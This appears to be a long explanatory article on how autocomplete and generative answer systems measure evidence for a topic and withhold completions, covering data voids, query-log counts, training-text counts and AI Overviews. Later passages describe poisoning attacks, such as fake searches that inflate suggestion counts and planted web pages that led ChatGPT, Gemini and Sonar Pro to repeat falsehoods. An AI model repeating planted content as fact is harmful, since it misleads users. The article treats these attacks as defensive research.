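# How text suggestion systems detect weakly supported topics and withhold completions

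## What a weakly supported topic is

A text suggestion system reads what a person has typed so far, called the prefix, and proposes what might come next, called the completion. Search engines, the most familiar case, suggest queries, while mail programs suggest phrases and code editors suggest lines of code. *Examining Autocompletion as a Basic Concept for Interaction with Generative AI* (Lehmann and Buschek, 2020) treats autocompletion more generally, as the extension of partial user input, and includes examples from code editors and from tools that finish sketches or page layouts.

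A text suggestion system works well on a topic like basketball, which many people search for and many web pages cover. A topic is weakly supported when the system's logs, training text and searchable documents contain little evidence about it, or evidence of poor quality. A village of 300 people or an event an hour old may be weakly supported. A completion on such a topic is more likely to be wrong, and it usually looks exactly like a completion on a well-supported one. The system can instead abstain, which means offering no completion or stating that it has no answer, or hedge, which means offering the completion but marking it as uncertain.

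### From prefix to screen

*Unifying Ranking and Generation in Query Auto-Completion via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the prefix "apps take me to the moo", typed into an app store's search box.

A conventional system looks for past queries that begin with the same characters the user has typed. It often stores them in a trie, a tree of characters in which each keystroke follows one branch. *DocQAC* (2026) describes a basic version in which the system goes to the point in the tree that matches the prefix and takes a small, fixed number of the stored queries below it. A ranking model then scores these candidates for relevance and popularity, filters remove some, and the rest appear under the search box. If no stored query begins with "apps take me to the moon", the lookup finds nothing and the user sees no suggestions.

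A language model can produce a completion even when no stored query matches the prefix, because it builds text piece by piece from probabilities learned in training. Yuan and colleagues warn that, for the moon prefix, a naive generative model might invent apps that literally carry people to the moon. Their system combines retrieval with generation. It collects candidates from an index of past queries and a search of the store's catalogue, puts both into the model's prompt, and has the model write the list from that material. The user then gets virtual-reality and space-exploration apps. In a live experiment on 10% of a commercial platform's traffic, keystrokes fell by 5.44% and adoption of suggestions rose by 3.46%. These figures don't measure how often a suggestion was wrong.

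A log-based system shows no completion by default where its logs are empty, but a generative system needs an explicit mechanism to withhold one. This can be a trigger, which determines before generation whether to produce a completion, or a filter, which determines afterwards whether to show it. Both typically compare a confidence score (here, a number meant to rise with the chance that the completion is right) with a threshold.

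Nearly empty logs cause more trouble than empty ones. *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation* (Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues, 2020) points out that a rare prefix has few competing queries, so a few mistaken or malicious ones can fill the list. The paper reports searches in Bing's logs for a health insurer "of ill", where "ill" was a common mistake for the abbreviation of Illinois. It also cites an estimate that about 0.5% of suggestions across 14 million common prefixes show signs of commercial manipulation. That figure may well understate the problem on rare prefixes, because common ones have the most competing queries.

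The distinction between the two designs has also become less clear. According to Google's current help page, its predictions reflect real searches, but it also predicts individual words and phrases based partly on word patterns from across the web. Google explained in a 2020 blog post that few people search for the name of the thing at the front of some particular object, but many search for "the front of a boat", so the system can still complete the end of a long and unusual query. Lehmann and Buschek note that it is hard to tell from the outside which method a system uses because the interface hides it.

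### Three reasons for doubt

Suppose someone types "See you on" in a mail program. A language model will spread its probability over the days of the week, perhaps 0.2 on each working day, because the text so far does not reveal which day the writer has in mind. More context, such as an earlier message proposing Thursday, would help, but more training data would not. A search box can handle this uncertainty by listing several options, since the user will recognise the right one. A mail program that shows a single phrase can wait for the writer to type more, because a "T" would narrow the options to Tuesday and Thursday.

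Suppose a user types "The mayor of" followed by the name of a small village. A definite answer exists, probably on a municipal web page, but the model's training text mentioned it rarely or never. The probabilities may again be spread thinly, this time over common surnames, or they may concentrate on one wrong name, which is worse. A list of five surnames is useless to somebody who does not know the mayor. The system should look the fact up and, if the lookup fails, suggest nothing.

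The third prefix is "The Sutherland Springs shooter was", typed in the first hours after a gunman attacked a church in that Texas town in November 2017. The problem lies outside the model, because little reliable information about the attacker was available yet and a search would return the rumours. Retrieval, which fixes the problem of the missing mayor, could make this completion worse while raising its score, because ten pages repeating one rumour look like ten pieces of evidence. The system should withhold or hedge the completion and check again soon, since reliable reporting may arrive within the day.

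A score of 0.2 could come from any of these situations, so a builder can't choose a remedy from the score alone. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, makes a similar classification for chatbots and question answering, separating problems with the query from gaps in the model's knowledge. However, it counts both ambiguous questions and questions that nobody could answer as query problems. Separating the two is useful for completions, because a menu of options resolves an ambiguous prefix but doesn't help with an unconfirmed rumour. The survey also describes one way to isolate the model's own lack of knowledge, in which the system clarifies the input in several ways and attributes any remaining uncertainty to the model.

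### Data voids

Research on search engines calls the third kind of doubt a "data void". In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) apply the name to search terms for which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Michael Golebiewski worked at Microsoft Bing, and danah boyd at Microsoft Research and the institute Data & Society.

The researchers' clearest example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google each reported tens of thousands of results for it, but the first page held mostly automatically generated entries from weather, property and directory services. The researchers found only a very small number of Bing queries for the name in all of February 2018, and suspected that they had made those themselves. Anyone who built a website about the town and did a little search optimisation could have reached the first page.

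Sutherland Springs was just as obscure until the shooting. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit set out to tie the town, and then the attacker's name, to "Antifa", the left-wing movement. Golebiewski and boyd report that these users changed the first page of results and got "Antifa" into the search suggestions. Newsweek then ran a headline about the claim, which gave it more weight in search. A suggestion system that counted queries or pages would have measured rapidly growing support. Volume is a poor measure of reliability, especially for a topic that had almost no queries or pages the day before.

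Voids can also occur in the suggestions themselves. Few people begin a query with "Jews are", and according to Golebiewski and boyd, those who do often have disturbing intentions. The queries of this small, unrepresentative group therefore determine the completions everyone sees, even if nobody attacks the system.

To measure how common data voids are, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, collected 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media and ran them through Google in three waves. Google had warning banners for three kinds of void: low-quality results, low-relevance results, and rapidly changing results. About 1% of the queries produced a banner, nearly always the low-relevance one. The low-quality banner appeared on 0.021% of queries in October 2023, 0.015% in March 2024, and none in September 2024, although the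 average quality of results had barely changed. The researchers' own classifier flagged between 0.44% and 1.16% of result pages as low-quality voids, 29 to 58 times as many as Google had marked. A simple cutoff on website quality gave a similar range.

Those percentages do not apply to ordinary searches, because the sample consists of queries that somebody was urging others to look up, a known route into data voids. The classifier was also trained on Google's own banners, which appeared and disappeared between searches a few hours apart. Still, the study suggests that the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a topic is well supported.

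### When a prediction reads as a claim

A completion is a guess about what the user is going to type. Google states on its help page that predictions "aren't assertions of facts or opinions", but acknowledges that people might perceive them that way. Partly for this reason, it withholds some predictions that seem unlikely to lead to reliable content.

German courts had to decide whether the distinction holds. When users typed a certain businessman's name, Google suggested adding "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud). He had no connection with Scientology, and nobody had accused him of fraud. *Google Obliged to Delete “Autocomplete” Entries* (Raab, 2014) recounts that two courts in Cologne first rejected his claim because they found that the software merely analysed search behaviour, users knew this, and the suggestions therefore conveyed no message. In May 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice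 disagreed, holding that the suggestions conveyed a comprehensible link between the man and the negative terms, according to *Federal Supreme Court Rules on Google “Autocomplete” Suggestions* (Matzneller, 2013). WILMap's summary of the ruling, *Google Autocomplete, VI ZR 269/12*, says the court treated Google as a creator of content but did not require it to check every suggestion in advance. Google became liable once it knew of the violation. In 2014 the Cologne appeal court ordered the company to stop the "Scientology" suggestion but awarded the man no damages.

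The ruling concerned personality rights and did not measure how readers interpret suggestions. The case is still directly relevant to data support because, as Matzneller notes, no search result seemed to link the man to Scientology or fraud. Support for the suggestion came from the query logs and not from the documents.

The problem is worse with a language model. The search suggestion "Name, fraud" at least reflects something people searched for. "The mayor of the village is Anna Weber" is a complete statement, and a user who accepts it in an email has made that statement to someone else. A search completion is right if it matches what the user wanted, but a factual sentence also has to be true, and users can accept false ones.

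### Counting silence and errors

However a builder defines "wrong," two numbers describe the trade-off between showing more completions and showing fewer wrong ones. Suppose a system receives 1,000 prefixes and shows completions for 600 of them, and 30 of those completions are wrong. Its coverage, the share of prefixes that get a completion, is 60%. Its error rate among shown completions, which the technical literature calls selective risk, is 30 out of 600, or 5%. Neither number means much alone, since a system could reach an error rate of zero by showing only ten very safe completions.

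Neither number measures whether the system was right to withhold completions for the other 400 prefixes. If it had good completions for 300 of them, it was far too cautious, but finding that out requires generating and checking text that no user saw. Wen and colleagues list separate measures for needless abstention in question answering. They also describe a combined score called effective reliability, which subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones and divides by the total number of questions. Here it would be (570 − 30) / 1,000, or 0.54. This formula gives the harm of a wrong answer the same weight as the benefit of a right one, which may suit a quiz better than a medical note. In practice, the threshold for showing a completion has to depend on the actual harms and benefits.

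A confidence score is calibrated when it matches the observed rate of right completions, so that of 100 completions scored 0.8, about 80 are right. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the score ranks right completions above wrong ones. It is the chance that a random one of the 570 right completions scores higher than a random one of the 30 wrong ones, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

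A score can have good calibration or good ranking without the other. If all 600 completions receive a score of 0.95 and 570 are correct, calibration is perfect, but AUROC is 0.5 because the score cannot separate errors from correct completions. Halving every score in a good ranking leaves AUROC unchanged but makes calibration much worse. A filter needs good ranking to remove the worst completions, and it also needs good calibration if users are promised a particular error rate.

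### Silence for other reasons

Weak support is only one cause of an empty suggestion list. Search engines also suppress completions that are hateful, sexual, violent or defamatory, largely regardless of how much evidence supports them. Hazen and colleagues describe an "N-strike" rule that drops every suggestion for a prefix if a set number of its top candidates are offensive, because removing only the offensive candidates the system detects would let undetected ones move up. In 2020 neither Google nor Bing offered anything after "muslims are" or "catholics are", although candidates for such prefixes existed and earlier versions had displayed them.

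Safety and groundedness need different tests. In Yuan and colleagues' system, a safety model trained on human judgments checks for policy violations, while a groundedness check runs each suggestion through the store's search engine to see whether it returns reasonable results. Training then combines these scores with others in a weighted sum, so a low total doesn't show which check failed. To know why the system withheld a completion, a builder has to record the reason separately.

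Sometimes the checks depend on each other. "Serial killer" followed by a person's name is an ordinary query if the person is one and defamatory otherwise, so Hazen and colleagues would have the system consult a trusted knowledge base before showing it. Google's policy bars predictions that accuse people of serious malevolent acts without well-established evidence. More evidence can lift that kind of suppression, but not the suppression of a slur.

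Users cannot see why a completion is missing, so they supply their own explanations. In late July 2024, two weeks after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump, typing "attempted assassination of tr" into Google brought up Harry Truman but not Trump. AP's *Google autocomplete results around Trump lead to claims of election interference* (2024) reports that posts calling this election interference drew more than a million likes and shares. Google blamed its automatic protection against predictions about political violence, which was out of date even before the attack. Another possibility, Thorsten Joachims of Cornell University told AP, is that the query was not frequent enough over the period the system averages. Google attributed a related gap, after "President Donald", to a bug, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

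Much the same thing happened with generated answers in October 2026, when Google's AI Mode, a chatbot inside its search engine, declined to tell users in the United States who had won the 2020 presidential election. Google called it a technical gap, and Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, objected that nobody outside the company could check that explanation. Weak support cannot have been the reason, since reporters who connected through other countries got a direct answer.

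## Measuring how much evidence a topic has

To withhold completions on weakly supported topics, a system needs a way to measure support. It can count past searches for the topic, examine the pages a completion would lead to, or count mentions of it in the text that trained its language model. Each method only approximates the amount of reliable evidence, which is what a builder wants to know.

### Counts in the query logs

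Popularity is the simplest measure. The system goes through its logs from a set period in advance, drops every query below a minimum count, and stores the rest. Mitra and Craswell's *Query Auto-Completion for Rare Prefixes* (2015) used 724,340 distinct queries from two months of AOL's logs and about a million from one week of Bing's. According to YouTube's help page *Find videos faster*, predictions may be missing because a search term isn't popular or is too new. Predictions for new terms may take a few days or weeks to appear.

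The minimum count acts as an abstention rule even if the builder chose it only to keep the list small, and it covers a lot of ground. Mitra and Craswell cut real AOL queries at every character after the first complete word, then checked the resulting prefixes against the earlier logs. About half of them, 14,135 out of 28,674, had never occurred there. (People don't look for suggestions at every character, so the share of empty lists that users notice may be different.)

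A suggestion list can be empty even when a topic is well documented, as with a medieval treaty that scholars have studied at length but few people search for. A rare prefix also doesn't always make the user's intention hard to guess. Mitra and Craswell scored their systems by mean reciprocal rank, the average of a score given to each list: 1 if the query the user went on to submit is at the top, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and 0 if it is missing. Ranking by popularity alone scored 0.28 on frequent prefixes and 0.29 on rare ones that appeared in the logs. Mitra and Craswell suggest this is partly because rare prefixes tend to be longer and more specific, which leaves fewer candidates. A low count is therefore a poor sign that the system has misjudged what the user wants. It is also a poor guide to whether the completed query leads to useful results.

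For the prefixes with no match at all, Mitra and Craswell built completions from common query endings. They collected endings of every length from each query in the logs, so "bank of america" yields "america", "of america" and the whole phrase, and kept the 10,000 or 100,000 most common. When a user types "cheap flights fro", the system finds endings that start with the unfinished last word, such as "from seattle", and uses them to complete the query. A ranking model then orders these synthetic candidates alongside the ordinary ones, based on how often their word sequences occur in the logs and a neural network's estimate of how well the ending fits the beginning.

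On unseen prefixes the score rose from 0 to 0.18, while on frequent ones it rose only from 0.28 to 0.29. The method therefore helps people finish rare queries, but it does so without any new evidence about the topic. "High school" is among the most common two-word endings in the AOL logs, so a village's name followed by "hi" could bring up "high school" whether or not the village has one. That suggestion would be based on counts of query endings, almost all of them from searches about other places. One of the paper's examples is "cheapest flights from seattle to airport", which the neural network ranked seventh for its prefix. Mitra and Craswell acknowledge that they did not measure how often the method produces meaningless suggestions.

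A log-based system with a minimum count withholds completions for rare queries. If a builder adds common endings, the system can complete those queries too, so it needs another way to decide when to withhold. The same is true of Google's phrase-level predictions, such as the one that completes "the front of a boat" at the end of an unusual query. Storing two counts for each candidate, one for the full query and one for the ending, would help, because only the full-query count is evidence about the topic.

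### The price of a fake query

Anyone can also inflate log counts by submitting searches, and this is easiest for rare prefixes, where an attacker only has to reach the minimum count and doesn't have to outnumber existing completions. Suppose a system shows the eight most frequent completions of a prefix and requires each to have at least 20 searches in the past month. If the eighth completion of a popular prefix has 50,000 searches, an attacker has to submit more than 50,000 to displace it. If a prefix has no qualifying completions, 20 searches are enough to make the attacker's query the top suggestion.

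Hazen and colleagues note that manipulators have turned to misspelled words because those draw less traffic. Raising the minimum number of searches makes an attack harder, but it leaves more honest rare queries without suggestions. Counting distinct users instead of searches would stop one person with a script but would do less against a crowd, like the users who pushed "Antifa" into the suggestions for Sutherland Springs. A system could also look at who is making a rare query, since such queries often come from small groups with particular interests. Hazen and colleagues warn that doing this as people type can take a lot of computation and raises concerns about privacy and bias, for example if the system suppresses queries from certain groups more often than others.

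There are reasons both to lower the threshold for new topics and to raise it. Google explains that when its systems detect rising interest in a topic, they may show a trending prediction even if it is not the most common one overall. This helps someone looking for last night's game, but after a shooting it makes suggestions more likely to appear just when reliable reports are scarcest. Hazen and colleagues describe how, in systems that rank by recent frequency, a burst of derogatory queries about a politician can displace the neutral ones and stay in the list until the burst falls outside the time window. They propose treating sudden changes in query volume as a cue for human moderators, which seems right for weakly supported topics in general.

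### The pages behind a completion

Google's reliability check is based instead on what a search would find, and Google may withhold a prediction if reliable content seems unlikely. The company gives the example of the aftermath of a major news event, when it does not want autocomplete to seem to confirm a rumour. Google's help page still lists unconfirmed rumours after a news event among the predictions its systems try to prevent. Neither account gives a formula, a threshold or a count of the predictions withheld.

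Hazen and colleagues go further than Google, arguing that a search engine should not suggest any query whose results include problematic sites, however innocent the wording, because manipulators can also target the results of harmless queries. A search engine could apply this simply by running each candidate query in advance, averaging the quality ratings of the websites on the first page of results, and withholding the candidate if the average falls below a cutoff. Robertson and colleagues used such a cutoff to classify result pages, rather than suggestions, in their audit of Google's warning banners. With ratings from 0 to 1 and a cutoff of 0.5, they classed 0.83% of result pages as low quality in October 2023, 0.72% in March 2024 and 0.63% in September 2024.

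The ratings have gaps, however. In the first wave, only about 890,000 of the 1.4 million queries returned at least one rated website outside social media, so more than a third of the result pages had no score to average. The gaps are probably in the topics where the measure would be most useful to a suggestion system, because nobody is likely to have rated a village's own website or the directory pages around it.

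Outsiders cannot see which predictions Google withholds because their results are unreliable, so the closest public evidence is the banner audit. It tested banners above search results but not autocomplete, whose check may be stricter, looser or built differently.

The low-quality banners were unstable as well as rare. In June 2024 Robertson and colleagues took the 301 queries that had drawn a low-quality banner in October 2023 and ran them 73 times, a little over four hours apart. On average, 3.2% of the queries with a banner in one round had lost it by the next. Across all the rounds, 40 queries always had the banner, 166 never did, 90 gained and lost it, and five returned no results. For 25 of the 90 that changed, the banner appeared exactly when one particular web page was among the results. Combinations of up to three pages accounted for 67, though some of those matches may be coincidental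 because there were so many possible combinations. The banner evidently depended on the pages returned as well as the words of the query. A check on suggestions that worked the same way could offer a completion and withhold it a few hours later, even if knowledge of the topic hadn't changed.

Google also never showed the low-quality banner for queries containing an advanced operator. For example, "Covid vaccine detox site:naturalnews.com" produced no warning, even though it restricts the results to a single website with a quality rating of 0. Google might defend this in search as respect for the user's choice of source, but not in suggestions, where the system would be proposing the source.

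The audit's largest number, the 29 to 58 times as many voids found by the researchers' own model, depends on how reliable that model is. The model counted a page as a void only at a confidence of at least 90%. It used a graph connecting queries to the websites they returned, and was 93% accurate on held-out data, compared with 87% for a model that used only the query. It was much worse at predicting Google's later decisions. Between the first two waves, 74 queries gained a banner, and the model's thousand most confident predictions included 15 of them, though this is a harsh test because the banners are unstable.

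The definitions also hardly overlap. Only 17.9% of the pages on which Google placed a low-quality banner in October 2023 fell below the 0.5 cutoff for website quality, and only 0.45% of the pages below that cutoff had a banner. Both the model and the cutoff find far more voids than Google marked, so the order of magnitude looks fairly reliable, but a list of which topics are voids would depend heavily on the method. Robertson and colleagues suspect that Google set a very cautious threshold because it considered an unnecessary banner worse than a missing one. The balance should be different for autocomplete, because a missing suggestion means some extra typing for the user, which Google gives as a reason for being cautious with predictions about named people.

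### AI Overviews in data voids

AI Overviews are summaries written by a language model that Google places above its search results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of the feature's health answers, puts Google's monthly users at 2.5 billion. An overview responds to a finished query rather than a prefix, so the findings here come from question answering. But Google must still decide, as any suggestion system must, whether the available evidence is good enough to generate text.

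In May 2024, shortly after its launch in the United States, Google's AI Overviews feature showed users advice to eat rocks. Google's *AI Overviews*, a post from later that month, explains how this happened. Practically nobody had asked "How many rocks should I eat?" before, and hardly any website treated the question seriously. A geological software company had republished a satirical article on the question on its website, and the overview linked to that copy.

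Google designed the feature to show only information backed up by top web results, and in this case the information was backed up. But a check that compares a sentence with its source can't detect that the source is a joke, or that it is the only source. Google then improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited satire and user-generated content, and restricted the feature on queries where it wasn't proving helpful. It also aimed not to show overviews for hard news. Google reported content policy violations on fewer than one in seven million unique queries with overviews, but that figure covers harmful or obscene material, not wrong answers.

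Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) has a section on searches with little high-quality information, and describes improvements "designed to limit AI Overviews from appearing" on them. AI Mode, then a new experiment, would generally show ordinary web results when the system lacked high confidence in its answer. The document does not report how often either safeguard operates or how many bad answers it prevents.

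In an outside study, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026. Google showed an overview for 13.7% of them, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited. They found 11.0% of the claims unsupported: 4.1% conflicted with the cited pages or concerned a point on which those pages disagreed, and 7.0% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve.

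These were popular queries, so the study tested nearly the opposite of a data void. It is a useful baseline because claims went beyond their sources even where pages were plentiful. The cited websites were more credible on average than the other first-page results (0.73 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), but their credibility had little to do with whether the claims matched them. A system that checks only the quality of the pages will miss these errors. Across 19 subject categories, the researchers found no significant relation between how often overviews appeared and how many of their claims were unsupported, though 19 is a small number for detecting one.

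Most evidence from real voids comes from people who filled them deliberately. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026) recounts how the BBC reporter Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a fake article about the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tools then praised his hot-dog-eating talent. Google's spam policy now explicitly covers attempts to manipulate generated answers. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that Google says this only clarifies rules it already enforced.

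Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, did the same thing systematically. They invented 56 harmless falsehoods, such as a claim that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, and published one web page for each. Beforehand, they checked that each topic was empty by asking ChatGPT for everything it could find. They generally kept a topic only if the model searched the web and returned little or nothing. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro short questions about the falsehoods.

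The planted page appeared in 31% of responses, nearly always as a cited source. Only 26.8% of the responses that used its content carried any warning, so about 22% of all responses repeated the material without one. The rate depended on whether search engines could find the page, while a sceptical tone in the question made little difference. For pages on an established website, or on a new one that the researchers had submitted to Google for indexing, the rate was 42.3%. These made up 41 of the 56 pages and account for nearly all of the 31%, so the other 15, which search engines were left to discover on their own, must have contributed almost nothing.

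In this experiment, ChatGPT could report that a topic had no sources when none existed, but a single page on the topic was often enough to stop it from doing so. A suggestion system that counts documents would do no better with a threshold of one document. Requiring several independent sources would make an attack harder.

Judging pages by their style is not a promising alternative. In a side experiment, Guerra and colleagues found that ChatGPT was more likely to retrieve pages containing technical terms or statistics, with roughly double the odds for each, and less likely to retrieve pages written in fluent prose. These are only associations in one system, and a forger can easily add invented statistics to a page.

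None of this measures how often AI Overviews appear in naturally occurring voids today. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2025 in which generative answer engines often responded to questions they could not answer accurately instead of declining. Nobody outside Google has published a comparable figure for the limits it introduced in 2024.

### Counts in the training text

A language model that completes a sentence without searching relies only on its training, so the obvious measure of how much evidence it has on a topic is how often the training text mentions it. These counts vary widely between topics. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts the names of 215 countries and territories in the text used to train OLMo-2, an open model. A few, such as the United States and France, appear very often, while the vast majority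 appear far less often, and villages will appear much less often still.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) is the classic study of how the number of relevant training documents affects a model's accuracy. For each trivia question, the study counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", those are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

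Kandpal and colleagues found strong evidence that models do worse on rare questions because they were trained on few relevant documents, rather than because the questions are harder. Human annotators who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents, the reverse of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, once on a full collection of web text and once without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing those documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that originally had many, but changed it little on questions that had few, where accuracy was already poor.

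The percentages come from 2022 models, and newer models answer many more questions. The study also excludes questions with no relevant documents, because the researchers assumed that most of these zero counts were errors. The trivia questions mostly concerned facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, which is more support than a topic like the mayor of a small village would have. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of later work, that existing evaluation practices obscure how models behave on rare knowledge.

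A secondary result in Kandpal and colleagues' paper may be the most important one for a suggestion system. They also tried counting only the documents that mentioned the subject of the question. Overall, this count rose and fell with accuracy, but it did not predict accuracy for questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. A trigger runs before the completion exists, so it can count only what is in the prefix. If the prefix is "The mayor of" followed by a village's name, the trigger can count the documents that mention the village. A filter can check whether the training text ever connected the village with Anna Weber, but only after the model has proposed her name.

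In *QuCo-RAG*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a question-answering system that counts how often names appear in OLMo-2's training text, which has about 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), both before and while the model writes an answer. Before the model starts, the system looks up the names in the question and searches Wikipedia if their average count is below 1,000. After each sentence, it checks whether the names the sentence connects ever occur within 1,000 tokens of each other. If they never do, the system searches Wikipedia and has the model rewrite the sentence. Each count takes milliseconds because the text is indexed.

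On one set of questions that require combining several facts, a 7-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right answer 20.1% of the time without searching, 27.6% with the initial count alone, 30.2% with the check on generated sentences alone, and 32.7% with both. This fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding that the pair is more informative than the subject. The counts helped most clearly on names that occurred ten times or fewer, where two rival methods that relied on the model's own uncertainty did hardly better than no search. However, Min and colleagues used low counts only to trigger a search, and they suggest declining to answer as future work.

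Averaging the mention counts of the topics in a prefix can hide an obscure one. If a prefix names France, which the training text mentions 100 million times, and a village it mentions 12 times, the average is about 50 million and the prefix passes easily. Using the lowest count would be safer for catching obscure topics, but it would also trigger more often on misspellings.

Most builders don't have access to the training text of the model they use, but counts from a different text collection may be good enough. Kandpal and colleagues ranked questions by how much support each had in five large text collections, and the rankings were similar, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Min and colleagues applied counts from OLMo-2's training text to models from other companies, and the answers still improved, by 8.7 percentage points for GPT-5-chat on the same set of questions.

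### Counting phrases instead of names

Some questions, such as "Who said 'I think, therefore I am'?", contain no names to count. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, therefore counted how often n-grams (runs of one to five consecutive tokens) from questions and answers appeared in the 1.3-trillion-token training text of RedPajama, another open model.

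One score is the plain average of these counts. Its drawback is that common phrases outweigh rare ones. In a question about the Communist Manifesto, the three tokens that make up "Manifesto" occur about 1.6 million times in the training text, while "21, 1848", part of the publication date, occurs fewer than 5,000 times.

The other score asks how often each run of tokens continued in the way it does here:

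S(z) = 1/(T − n + 1) × Σ log [ (Count(gₜⁿ) + ε) / (Count(gₜⁿ⁻¹) + ε) ]

Here z is a text of T tokens, gₜⁿ is the run of n tokens that starts at position t, and gₜⁿ⁻¹ is the same run without its last token. The sum covers every position where a full run fits, and ε = 10⁻⁸ prevents division by zero. If each word is one token, and "mayor of" occurs a million times and "mayor of Ulm" 500 times, the ratio is 0.0005 and its natural logarithm is about −7.6. If a village's name never follows "mayor of", the logarithm for that phrase drops to about −32, so one unseen phrase can dominate the average.

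The formula also scores a phrase as perfectly predictable when even the shorter run is missing, because it divides ε by ε and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Anyone who uses the formula to measure support should handle this case separately, because it is common. In NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, 21.1% of four-token runs and 44.4% of five-token runs never occur in the training text. Many of these are ordinary phrases, such as "asked king to send him", so a missing phrase is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

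The counts were weak predictors of wrong answers. On open questions, phrase counts for the question had an AUROC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing. They showed no relation to accuracy when the model could read the answer in a supplied passage. The log-probability of the model's answer, a measure of how likely the model was to produce it, did better than any count. Zhang and colleagues then trained small decision trees, with and without the counts, to separate right answers from wrong ones. The test sets held equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would score 50%.

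| Question set | Log-probability only | With average counts | With n-gram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (open trivia questions) | 77.3% | 78.1% | 77.2% |
| NQ-Open (open search questions) | 58.8% | 72.7% | 55.2% |
| CoQA (answers in a passage) | 71.2% | 72.8% | 71.2% |

There are reasons to discount the large gain of 14 points on NQ-Open. A single cutoff on the log-probability reached 64.2% on the same questions, so the tree used for comparison was poor, and results varied widely between runs. The sets with counts also included the log-probability of the question, so the counts may not account for all of the gain. When Zhang and colleagues inspected one tree, they found that a count-based rule had isolated 57 wrong answers, including some where the model had only printed "Q:", the label that introduces a question. Catching those answers is useful, but a much simpler rule could also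 catch them.

### Why frequent text can still be wrong

The "Q:" answers are part of a broader pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that answers with very high counts were often wrong because they tended to be stock phrases or templates, while answers with mid-range counts were more often real names. A wrong answer can easily be more frequent than the right one. "Paris" occurs far more often than the name of any French village, so a filter that selected for frequency would give it as the birthplace of almost anybody.

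Counting how often two names occur together removes some of these errors, but it doesn't check how the two are related. The training text may mention Anna Weber and the village together fifty times because she runs the school. Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of the documents their method had classed as relevant and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained some of it. A document that does state the relation may still be wrong, and many documents repeat popular myths. Min and colleagues therefore treat a pair that never occurs together as a strong sign of a made-up claim, but they don't treat a pair that does occur together as proof that the claim is true.

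This suggests using counts to block completions but not to approve them, provided that a count of zero means the pair is really absent from the data. Min and colleagues match exact strings, so their system treats "NYC" and "New York City" as different places. If a false zero triggers an unnecessary search, their system loses only a little time, but a suggestion system that abstained because of it would lose a good completion. The software that picks out the names can also fail and leave nothing to count. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026), which uses counts from Wikipedia as a weak signal of factual accuracy, records these failures separately from pairs that the system looked up but did not find. A suggestion system needs the same distinction, or it will treat its own parsing errors as evidence against the completion.

 

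A real topic can also have a count of zero because it is newer than the text being counted. A collection of text from 2024 contains nothing about an organisation founded in 2025, so the organisation's name has the same count as a name the model invented. Min and colleagues recommend updating the index periodically. Between updates, a system can check whether a name missing from the index has recently begun to appear in searches or news, and if so, look it up before deciding that nothing supports it.

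## Estimating what the model knows before it generates anything

Training counts show what a language model had the chance to learn, but a model may retain nothing about a village's mayor who appears five times in its training data. A builder who can run the model can look for more direct evidence by examining how it processes the prefix, before it generates any of the completion.

Checking at this stage suits text suggestion because these systems generate a lot of text that nobody uses. A person typing a 60-character sentence gives the system up to 60 chances to suggest something. Each time, the model processes the prefix in one pass, then needs roughly one more pass for each token it adds. If a check after the first pass stops the suggestion, the system skips the later passes and has no wrong completion to show.

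Almost all of the research has tested this on whole questions, so the results below come from question answering. Half-typed text raises further problems.

### Asking the model whether it can answer

The simplest method is to show the model a question and ask whether it knows the answer, yes or no. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama 2, an open model from 2023, in *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals*. The same wording made the model far too ready to answer on one question set and far too reluctant on another. The version with 7 billion parameters answered "no" for only 7.5% of the trivia questions it got wrong, and the 13-billion version for 14.2%. On PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, the larger version answered "no" for 81.8% of the questions it got wrong, but also for more than 60% of those it could answer.

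A model that nearly always answers "yes" may still favour "yes" more strongly for some questions than for others, so a builder can ignore the word and read its probability. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, z. The probability of "yes", with "no" as the only alternative, is:

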